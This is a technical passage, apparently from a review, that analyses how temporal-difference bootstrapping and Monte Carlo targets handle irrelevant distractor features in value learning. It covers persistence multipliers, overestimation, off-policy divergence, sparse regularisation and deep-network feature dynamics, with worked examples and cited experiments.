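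The factor 1 − γρ also determines how fast the weight changes when the agent learns in small steps. With step size η, an average TD update closes a fraction η(1 − γρ) of the gap between the weight and its final value. For Monte Carlo targets the fraction is η, however persistent the signal. Suppose a distractor has no correlation with reward but starts with an unwanted weight from random initialisation. With η = 0.01, Monte Carlo learning halves this weight in about 69 updates. TD learning also takes 69 if ρ is 0, but about 1,160 if ρ is 0.95 and 6,900 if ρ is 1. Bootstrapping is worse here only in speed. It also slows the growth of a spurious weight, so the weight may never grow by the full multiplier if training stops early.

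### Monte Carlo returns on the same data

The fair comparison for a multiplier of 100 is a regression of Monte Carlo returns on the same distractor. The return also adds up rewards over many steps, so the multiplier alone doesn't show that bootstrapping makes chance correlation worse.

Let the rewards be independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, unrelated to ξ. The correct weight is then zero, and any weight that a method learns is chance. Take a long sample of n steps. The spurious reward weight w₀ is the average of ξr, which has a standard deviation of 1/√n. LSTD divides this by 1 − γρ, so in units of 1/√n its weight has a standard deviation of

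1 / (1 − γρ)

The Monte Carlo weight is the average of ξG, where G is the return. Returns from nearby steps overlap, because G at one step contains the return from h steps later, discounted by γʰ. The covariance of two returns h steps apart is therefore γʰ/(1 − γ²). The distractor's readings have covariance ρʰ at the same distance. Since ξ and the rewards are independent, the covariance of the products ξG is

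γʰρʰ / (1 − γ²)

Adding this over all distances h, forward and backward, and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the Monte Carlo weight, again in units of 1/√n:

√[(1 + γρ) / ((1 − γ²)(1 − γρ))]

With γ = 0.99, the two formulas give:

| Persistence ρ | TD weight | Monte Carlo weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 17 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 71 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

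With 10,000 steps the unit is 0.01, so a distractor with a persistence of 0.95 typically gets a weight of about 0.17 from TD and 0.40 from Monte Carlo. The ratio of the Monte Carlo weight to the TD weight is √[(1 − γ²ρ²)/(1 − γ²)], which is at least 1. Bootstrapping alone therefore does not worsen the effect of chance correlation in this setting, and it greatly reduces the effect for signals that change quickly. The row for ρ = 1 assumes many long episodes, because such a signal can vary only between episodes.

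Independent reward noise is the most restrictive assumption. If the noise has a persistence of 0.95, a distractor with the same persistence will match it by chance more often, because two slow series can drift together for long stretches. Both weights then grow, to about 74 for TD and 242 for Monte Carlo, but the TD weight is still the smaller of the two.

Theory for tabular values supports the same conclusion. In *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, Pan and Schölkopf (2026) study TD in phases, where each phase draws n new short trajectories from every state and updates all the estimates at once. They prove that after many phases the variance of the TD estimate is at most that of a Monte Carlo estimate from n complete trajectories. The bootstrapped values come from earlier trajectories, so TD in effect averages over more trajectories. TD has no such advantage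 if all n trajectories lead to the same next state.

Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, calculate exactly how much TD reduces error relative to Monte Carlo on large fixed datasets. For each later state, they find the share of trajectories reaching it that first passed through the state being valued. The average of these shares, weighted by the variance each later state adds, equals the mean squared error of TD divided by that of Monte Carlo. In their main example, a company shows each visitor one of 100 versions of a web page, and the visitor may then go on to a common checkout page. Monte Carlo estimates each version's sales only from the visitors who saw it, while TD uses visitors from all versions to estimate how often people at the checkout buy. If one visitor in ten clicks through and one in ten of those buys, the formula gives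 TD a tenth of Monte Carlo's mean squared error.

The gain disappears if the checkout state also records which page the visitor saw. Cheikhi and Russo point out that no trajectories then share a checkout state, so TD has no data to pool across them. If the page doesn't affect purchases at the checkout, the record of it is a distractor with a persistence of 1. This matches the last row of the table, where TD and Monte Carlo do equally badly. If a distractor changes quickly, trajectories with different starts can still reach the same state later.

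An agent choosing between actions needs the difference between two values, and TD's advantage can be larger for this difference than for a single value. In simulated chains with five states per layer and 120 steps, Cheikhi and Russo found that TD's mean squared error was about 5 times smaller for a single value and up to 100 times smaller for a difference. Once two trajectories can reach a common state, TD uses the same estimate for everything that follows, so any error in that estimate cancels. A persistent distractor in the state would delay the point at which the trajectories can reach a common state, and so reduce TD's advantage.

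### When the features cannot represent the true value

When the correlation between a distractor and reward is more than chance, TD and Monte Carlo can disagree even with unlimited data.

Suppose the reward equals a variable s that is missing from the agent's features. s has variance 1 and is drawn independently at every step, so it carries no information about later rewards. The distractor ξ has a persistence of 0.95. A confounder affects both ξ and the reward at the same step, giving them a correlation of 0.2. The current ξ is still uncorrelated with the next step's reward.

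The Monte Carlo regression accounts for this because the returns include the later rewards, and it gives ξ a weight of 0.2, the best possible for a linear function of ξ. TD, which never compares ξ with later rewards directly, combines the correlation of 0.2 with the persistence of ξ, as though the correlation with reward would last as long as the signal does. This gives a weight of 0.2/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95), or about 3.4. The resulting value estimates have a typical error of 3.3, compared with 1 if ξ were ignored.

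If s is slow instead and the distractor ξ is new at every step, TD gives ξ a weight of 0.2 and Monte Carlo gives it 3.4. So TD gives a reward-correlated distractor too much weight when the distractor changes more slowly than whatever determines the reward, as a clock or a ramp easily could.

If s is among the features, the linear function can represent the true value exactly, so with enough data TD gives s the correct weight and ξ a weight of zero. In practice, agents often observe only part of the state or have features that describe it roughly.

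The error is bounded when the data come from the policy being evaluated. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues quote a bound for LSTD in which the error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times that of the best linear approximation, plus a term for limited data. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 7.1. Monte Carlo regression reaches the best linear approximation, given enough data. Cheikhi and Russo likewise warn that the main guarantee for TD with approximate values is convergence to a limit with a larger error than Monte Carlo's.

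### Repeated fitting

The LSTD formula solves for the final weights exactly. Deep agents instead fit a network to a set of targets, compute new targets from the result and fit again. Each fit leaves an error of its own, perhaps because training stops too soon, and the next targets contain it. If every fit adds an error of ε in the same direction, the total approaches

ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε / (1 − γ)

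If every fit adds an error of ε in the same direction, the accumulated error approaches ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99. Independent errors partly cancel and typically total ε/√(1 − γ²), or about 7ε. Repeated training on the same data seems more likely to produce consistent errors than independent ones. Monte Carlo targets contain no earlier estimates, so the error of one fit does not enter the targets of the next.

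Pan and Schölkopf quote an older bound with the same structure, from Kearns and Singh's work on phased TD. In this bound, the sampling error of each phase can accumulate by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ). Pan and Schölkopf also note that the bound becomes useless for Monte Carlo returns, because it grows without limit as updates use longer trajectories, even if the rewards are bounded. It therefore shows how errors in TD can grow, but it can't be used to rank TD against Monte Carlo.

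New data can correct such errors only if it includes the states where the errors begin. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) illustrate this in *DisCor* with a tree of seven states where the agent earns reward only at the bottom. The agent visits each bottom state less often than the states above, so the values at the bottom stay wrong for longer. Meanwhile, it trains the values of the upper states on targets computed from those wrong values. Because several states share features, updating the value of one state can also make another state's correct value wrong.

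Kumar and colleagues tested Q-learning on small problems with a network that could represent the optimal values. They removed sampling error by training the network on every possible transition, and varied only how much each transition counted. When they weighted transitions according to the agent's current policy, the error sometimes settled well above zero. When they weighted them according to a replay buffer of data from past policies, the error sometimes rose sharply, even after the agent had come close to the best return. Sparse or noisy rewards made learning worse.

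They also prove that in a family of problems with 2ᴴ states, Q-learning may need a number of backups proportional to at least γ⁻ᴴ. This bound is exponential in H but grows slowly for typical discount factors. With γ = 0.99 and H = 20, which means about a million states, γ⁻ᴴ is only about 1.2. The experiments are therefore the better evidence, though none included distractor features. Distractors would presumably make the problem worse, because the agent would see each distinct observation less often.

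Moving targets also create noise that would not exist in ordinary regression. Bordelon and colleagues calculated how the error of linear TD changes during training when each update uses a new batch of B trajectories. With a fixed step size η and discount factor γ, the error stops falling at a level proportional to ηγ²/B. If γ is zero, TD becomes a regression on immediate rewards, and this plateau vanishes as long as the features can represent the reward. Their rewards had no noise, so the remaining error came from the random choice of trajectories and the changing estimates inside the targets. In an experiment with the mountain car task, in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, the plateau rose with the step size and fell with the batch size, as predicted. Gradually reducing the step size avoids the plateau. The theory assumes fixed features and a fixed policy, so it doesn't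 cover the feedback that arises when the agent acts on its estimates.

### The maximum over actions

Control backups can overestimate values by a large amount, which SAC and TD3 counter with a second critic. Suppose all 18 actions on an Atari console are equally good, and each value estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The largest estimate is then about 1.8 too high on average. With two actions, it is about 0.56 too high.

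The inflated value becomes part of a target, and later backups can inflate it again. If independent errors of the same size occurred at every backup, the bias would approach 0.99 × 1.8 / 0.01, or about 180, even though the errors average to zero. The bias should be smaller in real agents because their actions differ in value, and because an agent that tries an overrated action gets a lower return than it estimated.

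A distractor inflates the maximum over actions, on average, only if its weight differs between actions, because a shared weight cancels when the agent compares them. If each of the 18 actions has its own random weight on the distractor ξ, some action will look good at almost any value of ξ. With independent weights of standard deviation 0.1 and a normally distributed ξ, the maximum is about 0.15 too high on average, even though the distractor adds nothing on average to the value of any single action. The agent's choice will also depend on ξ. A policy that is greedy on Monte Carlo estimates would make the same wrong choices, but the inflated values would not enter its training targets.

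Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a related feedback loop in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*. When an action earns a reward r, the network raises that action's value in the current state and, because consecutive states look alike, in the next state too. The maximum then tends to pick the same action for the next target, which raises its value again. If the agent keeps replaying one such transition, the value approaches r/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 can push the estimate towards 100.

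As evidence, they trained an agent on the Atari game Alien and counted how often the best next action in a target was the action the agent had just taken. Random choice among 18 actions would produce fewer than two matches on average in a batch of 32 transitions, and they report consistently higher counts. But Alien is a maze game, where continuing in the same direction is often correct, so the count alone cannot show whether the matches come from good play or from the feedback loop. The mechanism is plausible for distractors, since a background that barely changes would make consecutive observations look even more alike.

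### Data from a different policy

Whether the persistence formula gives a finite weight also depends on where the data come from. When an agent follows its own policy for a long time, a feature is on average as large at the next step as at the current one, so its persistence ρ cannot exceed 1, γρ stays below 1, and the weight is finite. In off-policy data, the feature's average size can differ between the two steps, so this bound may not hold.

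Kolter and Ng give an example with two states and one feature, which equals 10 in the first state and 2 in the second. Their figures fit a chain in which both states lead to the first. The agent following this chain would spend nearly all its time in the first state, but the data contain both equally often. From the second state, the feature jumps from 2 to 10. Averaged over the data, the persistence is

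(10 × 10 + 2 × 10) / (10² + 2²) ≈ 1.15

With a discount factor of 0.95, γρ is about 1.10, so each backup multiplies the existing weight by about 1.10 and the weight grows without limit. LSTD still finds a weight that satisfies its equation, but repeated backups move the weight away from that solution.

A clock can cause the same problem without any change of policy. Suppose a feature counts the steps from 1 to 100, the experimenter cuts off every episode at step 100, and the agent bootstraps there as though the task continued. Because the clock is always larger at the next step, its average persistence ρ is about 1.015. With γ = 0.99, γρ is just above 1, so the weight grows without limit. Subtracting the clock's average reading lowers the persistence to 1 and brings the multiplier back to 100.

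*ℓ₁ Regularized Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning* (2016) describes most TD algorithms as unstable when they combine a linear value function with off-policy learning. It attributes this to the usual TD update not following the gradient of any error. Gradient TD methods were designed to follow such a gradient and are stable under these conditions. Rawat notes more generally that reinforcement learning has no global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings. The combination of bootstrapping, approximation and off-policy data, known as the deadly triad, is common in deep reinforcement learning.

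### Sparse and regularised TD

If most features are irrelevant, an obvious remedy is to penalise large weights. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and an L1 penalty to the sum of their absolute values. Kolter and Ng added both to LSTD. For a single feature with variance 1, and with β for the strength of the penalty per sample, the solutions are:

L2: w = w₀ / (1 − γρ + β)

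L1: w = (w₀ − β) / (1 − γρ) if w₀ is larger than β, and 0 if w₀ lies between −β and β

The L1 penalty acts on a feature's correlation with reward before the feature's persistence multiplies it. In an example with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, two features each have a persistence of 0.95. One is useful and has a reward weight of 1. The other is a distractor with a reward weight of 0.05 that arose by chance.

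| | No penalty | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful feature | 16.8 | 6.3 | 15.1 |
| Distractor | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0 |

The L2 penalty shrinks the distractor's weight and the useful feature's weight by the same proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't change. The L1 penalty removes the distractor and leaves 90% of the useful weight. L1 would also remove a useful feature with a small reward weight, so the penalty has to be larger than the chance correlations but smaller than the real ones.

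Kolter and Ng tested this on a chain of 20 states with a reward at each end. The agent had six useful features and up to several thousand that contained only random noise. Without the noise features, LSTD worked well with either an L1 or an L2 penalty. With 1,000 noise features, the L1 version learned a good policy from much less data than the L2 version. LSTD without a penalty did worst in all cases. The noise had little or no persistence from one step to the next, which makes it the mildest kind of distractor under the formula, so slowly drifting signals would have been a harder test.

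The second experiment used the mountain car. Grids of overlapping bumps at five resolutions described the car's position and speed, giving 1,365 features in total, and a random policy collected at most 500 samples. The L1 version learned to get the car up the hill in all 20 trials, while the L2 version and LSTD without a penalty never did. These features were redundant rather than irrelevant, since all except a constant depended on position or speed. The result is still a clear example of feature selection with fewer samples than features.

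Ghavamzadeh and colleagues later explained why the L1 version, which they call Lasso-TD, needs so little data. The part of the error that comes from limited data grows as √(d/n) for LSTD and as √(s log d / n) for Lasso-TD, where s is the number of features that a good approximation needs. With 6 useful features, 1,000 useless ones and 800 samples, the expression is about 1.1 for LSTD and 0.23 for Lasso-TD. The constants in front of the two expressions differ, so only the trend is meaningful, which is that the number of useless features enters the Lasso-TD bound through a logarithm.

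This bound requires a compatibility condition, roughly that the irrelevant features do not resemble the relevant ones too closely. Without it, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues prove only a slower rate, in which the error falls with the fourth root of n. Both bounds apply to a fixed policy at the states in the data, and both contain a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The noise that the penalty must exceed also includes random variation in the next state's value, which can be much larger than the variation in a single reward.

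Adding an L1 penalty to TD is also harder than adding one to a regression, because the penalised solution is a fixed point rather than the minimum of an error. Kolter and Ng's algorithm can fail to find that point from off-policy data, because A, which is a matrix when there are several features, may lack a property the algorithm needs. Enough samples from the agent's own policy guarantee that property. *A Dantzig Selector Approach to Temporal Difference Learning* (Geist, Scherrer and colleagues, 2012) proposes another way of favouring sparse solutions to avoid some of these difficulties.

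If a clock and a robot's position have identical readings throughout the data, only the sum of their weights affects the value estimates, so no penalty can reliably shift the weight from the clock to the position. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2025) prove in *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* that ordinary linear TD still converges at a known rate when features duplicate one another, though to a set of solutions rather than a single one. One of those solutions relies entirely on the clock, and it predicts as well as the others until the clock and position readings differ.

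## What does training on bootstrapped targets do to the features a neural network learns?

A deep network learns its hidden features from the same targets as its last-layer weights. *Short-to-Long* (Che, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2026) describes the feedback this creates. The targets shape the features, later predictions depend on those features, and the predictions become part of the next targets.

A network with one hidden unit is enough to show a difference from the linear case. Let s be a relevant input and ξ a distractor, independent of each other and both with variance 1. The hidden unit computes h = as + bξ and the output is V = wh, so the weight on the distractor is wb. Write δ for the target minus the estimate. A small gradient step of size η then changes the distractor's weight on average by

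η [(w² + b²) E[δξ] + ab E[δs]]

With fixed features, the change would be ηE[δξ]. The extra term ab E[δs] comes from errors about the relevant input, s. While the network is still learning to predict value from s, training strengthens the whole hidden unit, including its response to the distractor ξ.

If the correct value is s, the targets are exactly right, and a, b and w all start at 0.1, the distractor's weight rises from 0.01 to about 0.05 and then falls towards zero. In a linear function it would only fall. The rise also happens with Monte Carlo targets, but a TD learner uses the temporarily larger weight to compute its next targets.

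How much the features change during training depends on the network. In the "lazy" regime, which very wide networks can approach, they hardly change. *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation* (2019) proves that on-policy TD converges in this regime, so the linear calculations should be fairly accurate for such networks, but they are less accurate for networks whose features change a lot.

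### TD learns step-to-step differences first

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which parts of a value function TD learns early. They split the function into components that are eigenvectors of the policy's transition matrix. If a component with eigenvalue λ equals v in some state, its expected value one step later is λv. This λ corresponds to the persistence ρ of a distractor. A component with λ near 1 is smooth, meaning it barely changes from one step to the next, while one with λ = −1 changes sign at every step.

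For a table of values and a fixed policy, they show that the error in each component shrinks with training time t by a factor of

TD: e^−(1 − γλ)t

Monte Carlo: e^−t

where t is the number of updates multiplied by the step size. Monte Carlo learning treats all components alike, while TD is slow on the smooth ones.

For example, suppose an agent alternates between two states with true values of 11 and 9. The average, 10, is a component with λ = 1, and the alternation of ±1 around it has λ = −1. With γ = 0.99 and estimates that start at zero, the learner has picked up this much of each:

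| Training time | TD: average | TD: alternation | Monte Carlo: average | Monte Carlo: alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 8.6 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 9.9 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 1.00 |

At time 2, the TD estimates are about 1.2 and −0.8. Their difference is almost right, but their average is far too low. This is because the first TD targets contain only rewards, and the rewards that produce values of 11 and 9 are 2.09 and −1.89, which alternate around an average of only 0.1.

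Lyle and colleagues' theorem includes a similar result for the Bellman error, which they call the TD error. When the components are orthogonal, the squared TD error is the sum of the squared errors in the components, each multiplied by (1 − γλ)². In the example, an error in the alternation adds about 40,000 times as much to the squared TD error as an equally large error in the average. They also state that the sum is an upper bound when the components are not orthogonal, but that can't hold in general, because the square of the combined error along two nearly parallel components can exceed the sum of the separate squares. The convergence rates don't depend on the bound.

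A neural network tends to give similar values to inputs that look similar, and consecutive states usually look similar. Lyle and colleagues argue that early TD targets work against this tendency, because the network has to learn how neighbouring states differ before the targets contain much of what those states have in common. To test whether this has a lasting effect, they trained networks on rapidly oscillating sine functions and then on a value function. After the switch, the networks interpolated badly between the training states.

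They also fitted a smooth function to the values of some states in randomly generated problems and tested it on the rest. When the targets contained only the non-smooth components, more training states did not improve the predictions. Targets that summed rewards over more steps before bootstrapping gave better generalisation as the data grew.

Lyle and colleagues didn't add or vary any distractors, so the connection between their results and distractors is an inference. A network that must separate two similar observations can use anything that differs between them, including background noise. The theory suggests the reverse for a slow distractor such as a clock, because a clock has λ near 1 and TD learns its contribution late. Slow signals are dangerous because they can reach a large final weight, as with the multiplier 1/(1 − γρ).

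### Measuring how updates spread between states

An update for one state usually changes a network's predictions for other states, which Lyle and colleagues call interference. To measure it, they sampled transitions from an agent's replay buffer, took one training step on each transition separately, and recorded how much that step changed the prediction for every sampled state. This gives a matrix with one row per training step and one column per state.

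In a lookup table, each step changes only the value of its own state, so the matrix is diagonal and has full rank. If the value function had a single parameter, all rows would be proportional and the rank would be one. The "update rank" is the number of singular values larger than a tenth of the largest. For example, singular values of 10, 4, 0.9 and 0.2 give an update rank of 2. The lower the update rank, the more widely updates spread across states.

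The update rank of deep Q-learning agents on Atari games started low and was much higher after 5 million frames. In games with frequent rewards, the update matrix came to resemble that of a lookup table. Agents trained without any reward kept a low rank, as the theory predicts, because their true values are the same everywhere and give the network no differences to fit.

To compare value learning with policy learning, Lyle and colleagues used ProcGen, a set of 16 games with program-generated levels. They trained agents on ten levels per game, with four random seeds. The PPO algorithm used one network for both the actor and the critic, while DAAC used a separate network for each. DAAC's critic had the highest update rank early in training in every game, and the actors generally had the lowest.

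This fits the claim that TD discourages generalisation, but the actor and critic differ in more than bootstrapping. The critic predicts values and the actor predicts action probabilities, so their matrices measure different quantities. A critic trained on Monte Carlo returns would have been a better control. In a separate test on Atari data, fresh networks trained to reproduce an agent's advantages (each action's value minus the average over actions) had the lowest update rank of the methods compared. Networks trained to reproduce the full values had a higher rank. Neither method bootstraps, so the function a network is trained to fit also affects the rank.

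Treating states separately can also make TD more stable. Lyle and colleagues simulated a ring of 50 states with a single reward and trained on 40 of them, using value functions that generalised to different degrees. With γ = 0.99, the function that generalised most broadly diverged under TD. Under Monte Carlo learning, it did not diverge, and it predicted the ten untrained states better than the narrower functions did. Monte Carlo targets stay fixed, but TD targets include the function's own estimates, so broad generalisation let each update disturb the targets for other states.

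### Distilling an agent into a fresh network

If early targets leave lasting damage, a new network trained only to copy the finished agent's outputs should avoid it. This kind of training is called distillation. Lyle and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on four Atari games for 50 million frames, then trained new networks on data from the agents, with as many updates as an agent would make in 10 million frames. Some new networks copied the agent's values for all actions, and others copied only its choice of action.

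Each network was tested on whether it kept its choice of action after random noise was added to the image, and whether it behaved consistently on blends of two images. Both kinds of copy did better than the original agent. The networks that copied actions were the most robust and matched or nearly matched the original agent's score in three of the four games.

In ProcGen, networks distilled from the PPO agents' policies had about the same gap between training and test scores as the original agents, or a smaller one, depending on the game. Test scores, measured on levels the agents had never seen, improved clearly in five games: bigfish, caveflyer, chaser, climber and bossfight.

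Lyle and colleagues credit both the absence of TD gradients and the fixed targets. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since the new networks also learned from a mature agent's data rather than from data that changed as the agent improved. The ProcGen results are also indirect evidence about backups, because PPO trains its actor by policy gradient and TD gradients enter only through the shared critic. These experiments come closer than the theory to testing irrelevant inputs, since they included noisy images and ProcGen levels that differ in appearance. But none of them varied a structured distractor alone, because the noise covered every pixel and the new levels also had new layouts, which are relevant to the task.

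### Critics that fit their own noise

A critic starts with random weights, so its first estimates are noise. On a transition with zero reward, the target is only γ times one of those estimates. Exact backups would shrink the noise by a factor of γ each time. Cetin, Ball and colleagues found in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) that a critic trained from camera images can instead learn to reproduce the noise, a failure they call catastrophic self-overfitting.

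Agents that learn from images do much better when each image is shifted by a few random pixels during training, even in tasks where the camera stays fixed relative to the robot. In one experiment on Cheetah Run, a simulated running task, the agent's performance improved slightly when the shifts were switched off after the first 500,000 training steps. The shifts therefore seemed to matter mainly early in training.

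To study this phase, they collected 15,000 transitions from a random policy in Cheetah Run and trained a critic to convergence on this fixed dataset. The critic's targets used the next action recorded in the data, a method called SARSA. They then trained an actor to choose the actions with the highest value under the converged critic. The best trajectory in the data had a return of 10.8.

| How the critic was trained | Return of the resulting policy |
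|---|---|
| Images with random shifts | 86.5 ± 11.3 |
| Images without shifts | 9.2 ± 12.1 |
| No shifts, encoder frozen at its random initial weights | 43.6 ± 20.2 |
| No shifts, encoder copied from the agent with shifts and then frozen | 77.6 ± 18.5 |
| Physical measurements of the robot instead of images | 79.1 ± 7.7 |
| No shifts, rewards normalised | 38.6 ± 16.5 |
| No shifts, targets with ten steps of reward | 36.5 ± 20.3 |

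The network's convolutional encoder turns the image into features. Training it without shifts gave a worse policy than leaving its weights random, although the ranges nearly overlap. This supports the idea that the damage is in the learned features. A critic using the robot's physical measurements did well without shifts.

The critic trained without shifts also had the lower TD loss, 0.0021 compared with 0.021, so a small TD loss didn't mean accurate values. Throughout training, its estimates agreed almost perfectly with its own targets but correlated less with the actual discounted returns than the estimates of the critic trained with shifts did. Early in training, its errors were much larger on transitions with zero reward, where it had only its own noise to fit.

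Cetin and colleagues attribute the problem to training an unregularised convolutional encoder with only the TD loss when rewards are small and rare at first. Normalising the rewards or adding up ten of them in each target helped, presumably because the real signal became larger relative to the noise. The ten-step targets also put less weight on the bootstrapped estimate, so that result doesn't show whether the larger signal or the reduced bootstrapping mattered. They did not train a critic on full Monte Carlo returns.

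The features' response to small changes in the image was on average 2.85 times larger in the encoder trained without shifts. That encoder's gradients varied abruptly between neighbouring positions in the image, and averaging them over many batches didn't smooth them out. The critic became less sensitive to the action, so most of the erroneous variation in its estimates came from the observation.

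A critic that reacts strongly to fine detail and only weakly to actions would probably react to irrelevant detail too. Cetin and colleagues didn't test this, because the task's images stayed the same apart from the random shifts. The shifts mostly cut off background at the edges, but they attribute the benefit to smoother encoder gradients rather than to hiding the background.

### Features of consecutive states grow alike

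*DR3* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) describes feature co-adaptation, a problem that appears after long training on a fixed dataset. The network computes a feature vector φ(s, a) just before its output, and the dot product φ(s, a)·φ(s′, a′) for consecutive state-action pairs keeps increasing, even though no term in the training loss rewards this. The dot product can grow because the vectors point in more similar directions or because they become longer.

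They trained four kinds of value function on a random 1% of the data from an earlier agent on two Atari games:

| Method | What the target contains | Dot products |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised regression | The Monte Carlo return | Low and stable |
| Offline SARSA | The estimate for the recorded next action | Low and stable |
| TD-learning | The estimate for next actions drawn from the data's policy | Keep rising |
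| Q-learning | The estimate for the best next action | Keep rising |

Offline SARSA uses Bellman backups but doesn't have the problem, so backups alone don't cause it. The TD-learning version estimates the same values as SARSA but may use next actions not in the dataset. The average Q-value stayed fairly stable even while the dot products rose, so developers who watch only the average could miss the problem.

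Their explanation concerns networks with many more parameters than data points. Many settings of the parameters then fit the data equally well, and the noise in gradient training determines which of them the network ends up with. Under a simplified model of this noise, training favours small values of

R = Σ ‖∇Q(s, a)‖² − γ Σ ∇Q(s, a)·∇Q(s′, a′)

where ∇Q is the gradient of the value estimate with respect to the parameters. For the weights of the last layer, this gradient is just φ. The first sum also appears in ordinary regression and favours small gradients. The second comes from bootstrapping and favours large dot products between consecutive pairs.

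In SARSA on complete data, every next pair is also the current pair of another transition. The sum of the dot products then can't exceed the sum of the squared gradient norms, so R is at least (1 − γ) Σ ‖∇Q(s, a)‖², and training can still reduce R by keeping the gradients small. If a next pair never appears as a current pair, the sum of squared gradient norms doesn't limit its gradient, and the dot product can grow. This problem affects any algorithm that picks the next action with its current policy, including Q-learning, SAC and TD3.

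Larger dot products matter because they can make TD unstable. Kumar and colleagues prove that linear TD on fixed features fails to converge if

Σ φ(s, a)·φ(s′, a′) ≥ (1/γ) Σ φ(s, a)·φ(s, a)

Dividing the left-hand sum by Σ φ·φ gives an average persistence ρ, so the condition is γρ ≥ 1. Kolter and Ng's two-state example diverges under the same condition. In that example, the data caused the high persistence, but a deep network can create it by changing its features.

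When a Q-function that already performed well and had small dot products was trained further on the fixed data, its performance fell immediately and the dot products rose. This happened with both ordinary Q-learning and CQL, an algorithm that penalises high values for actions unlike those in the data. The training loss stayed low, so the networks were still fitting their targets. Adding a penalty on the dot products raised the average score of another algorithm, REM, from 25.9 to 60.2 over 17 games with 5% of the data. This makes it more likely that co-adaptation is a cause of poor performance rather than just a symptom.

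Kumar and colleagues didn't vary any irrelevant inputs, but a simple calculation suggests how a distractor could contribute. Suppose the part of φ that describes the task has a squared length of 1 and changes completely at every step, so its dot product with the next step's features is zero. Now add a part with a squared length of 9 that describes an unchanging background. The ratio of the dot product between consecutive features to their squared length rises from 0 to 9/10. A static background can't push this ratio above 1 on its own, but it reduces the amount of co-adaptation needed to make learning unstable.

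An agent could plausibly run into both the problem Kumar and colleagues found and the one Lyle and colleagues found, in which networks learn to treat states too separately, though the two findings seem contradictory. The two groups measured different things. Update rank describes a random sample of states, while the dot products concern only consecutive pairs and can rise just because the feature vectors get longer. The problems also appear at different stages of training. Cetin and colleagues note that self-overfitting occurs in the first training steps, whereas earlier work by Kumar's group found networks losing distinctions between states later on.

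### A rewarded action that keeps winning the maximum

The feedback loop that Chen and colleagues describe in their 2026 analysis of deep Q-learning also depends on consecutive states having similar features. The usual network for discrete actions has a shared encoder φ and a separate output for each action. A reward for action a in state s therefore raises the value of a in a similar next state s′ but not the values of the other actions there, so the maximum over actions in s′ tends to select a again.

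The strength of the loop is easy to calculate if the encoder is fixed and each output is linear. A training step that raises Q(s, a) by some amount raises Q(s′, a) by κ times that amount, where

κ = φ(s)·φ(s′) / ‖φ(s)‖²

Suppose all outputs start at zero and the agent keeps replaying one transition with a positive reward r. Then Q(s′, a) is always κQ(s, a). As long as κ isn't negative, the target is r + γκQ(s, a), and the estimate approaches

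Q(s, a) = r / (1 − γκ)

If the two states have identical features, κ is 1 and the limit is r/(1 − γ), the same as Chen and colleagues' limit. If their features have no similarity, κ is 0 and the limit is r. With γ = 0.99, the static background from the previous example gives κ = 0.9 and a limit of about 9.2r, even though the background is unrelated to the reward.

A real agent also trains on what happened after s′. If it took action a there, that transition pulls Q(s′, a) towards its correct value and weakens the loop. The inflated estimate should last longest if the agent rarely tried a in s′, because there is then little data to correct it.

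Chen and colleagues counted repeated actions in Alien, but good play in a maze could also explain the repetition. Their count also covers all transitions in each batch, even though the proposed loop needs a positive reward. Comparing rewarded transitions with unrewarded ones would have been a better test of the loop.

The ablation tests the loop more directly. When a transition has a positive reward, Chen and colleagues' algorithm doesn't let the target use the same action in the next state. This rule clearly improved performance on Alien. On Amidar, BankHeist and Breakout, the differences were smaller, and in some cases the version without the rule did as well or slightly better.

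Chen and colleagues suggest that the loop has more chances to inflate values in Alien because rewards are frequent there, while some amplification may help in games where rewards are rare. The rule may also set targets too low when repeating the action is best, which could offset its benefit in some games. Since the effect was clear in one game out of four, the loop looks like a plausible problem in particular games rather than a general explanation of unstable Q-learning.

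They also looked for uneven growth in the network's weights by dividing each layer's largest weight by its 99th-percentile weight. This ratio rose as the agent trained more often on each piece of data, mainly in the layers after the encoder, and stayed comparatively stable in the convolutional layers. Repeated training on bootstrapped targets may therefore affect how a network uses its features as much as the features themselves. None of the experiments changed the background or added irrelevant inputs, so only the calculation supports the link between distractors and κ.

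### Imperfect targets can still teach useful features

Bootstrapped targets can be informative even when they are inaccurate. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* for a network with one hidden layer in a family of artificial problems. Each observation has d numbers, and the rewards depend on unknown quadratic combinations of them. One TD update of the whole network moves its predictions 2(d + 1) times as far towards the useful signal as an update of the output layer alone, or 22 times with d = 10. Once the network has learned something about the last stage of an episode, even an inaccurate estimate there can help it learn useful features for an earlier stage that has no reward.

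The network does have to pick out relevant features in these problems, because only a few of the possible quadratic combinations of inputs need to matter. With 20 inputs, there are 209 such combinations, apart from a constant. But the irrelevant combinations outside the problem's hidden structure are unpredictable from one step to the next, which makes them the easiest kind of distractor for TD. Li and colleagues also give every stage its own network and collect fresh data for each update. Consecutive states therefore share no parameters, which rules out both co-adaptation and Chen and colleagues' loop. The theorem shows that bootstrapping doesn't inevitably ruin features, but it has little bearing on agents that share one network across all states.

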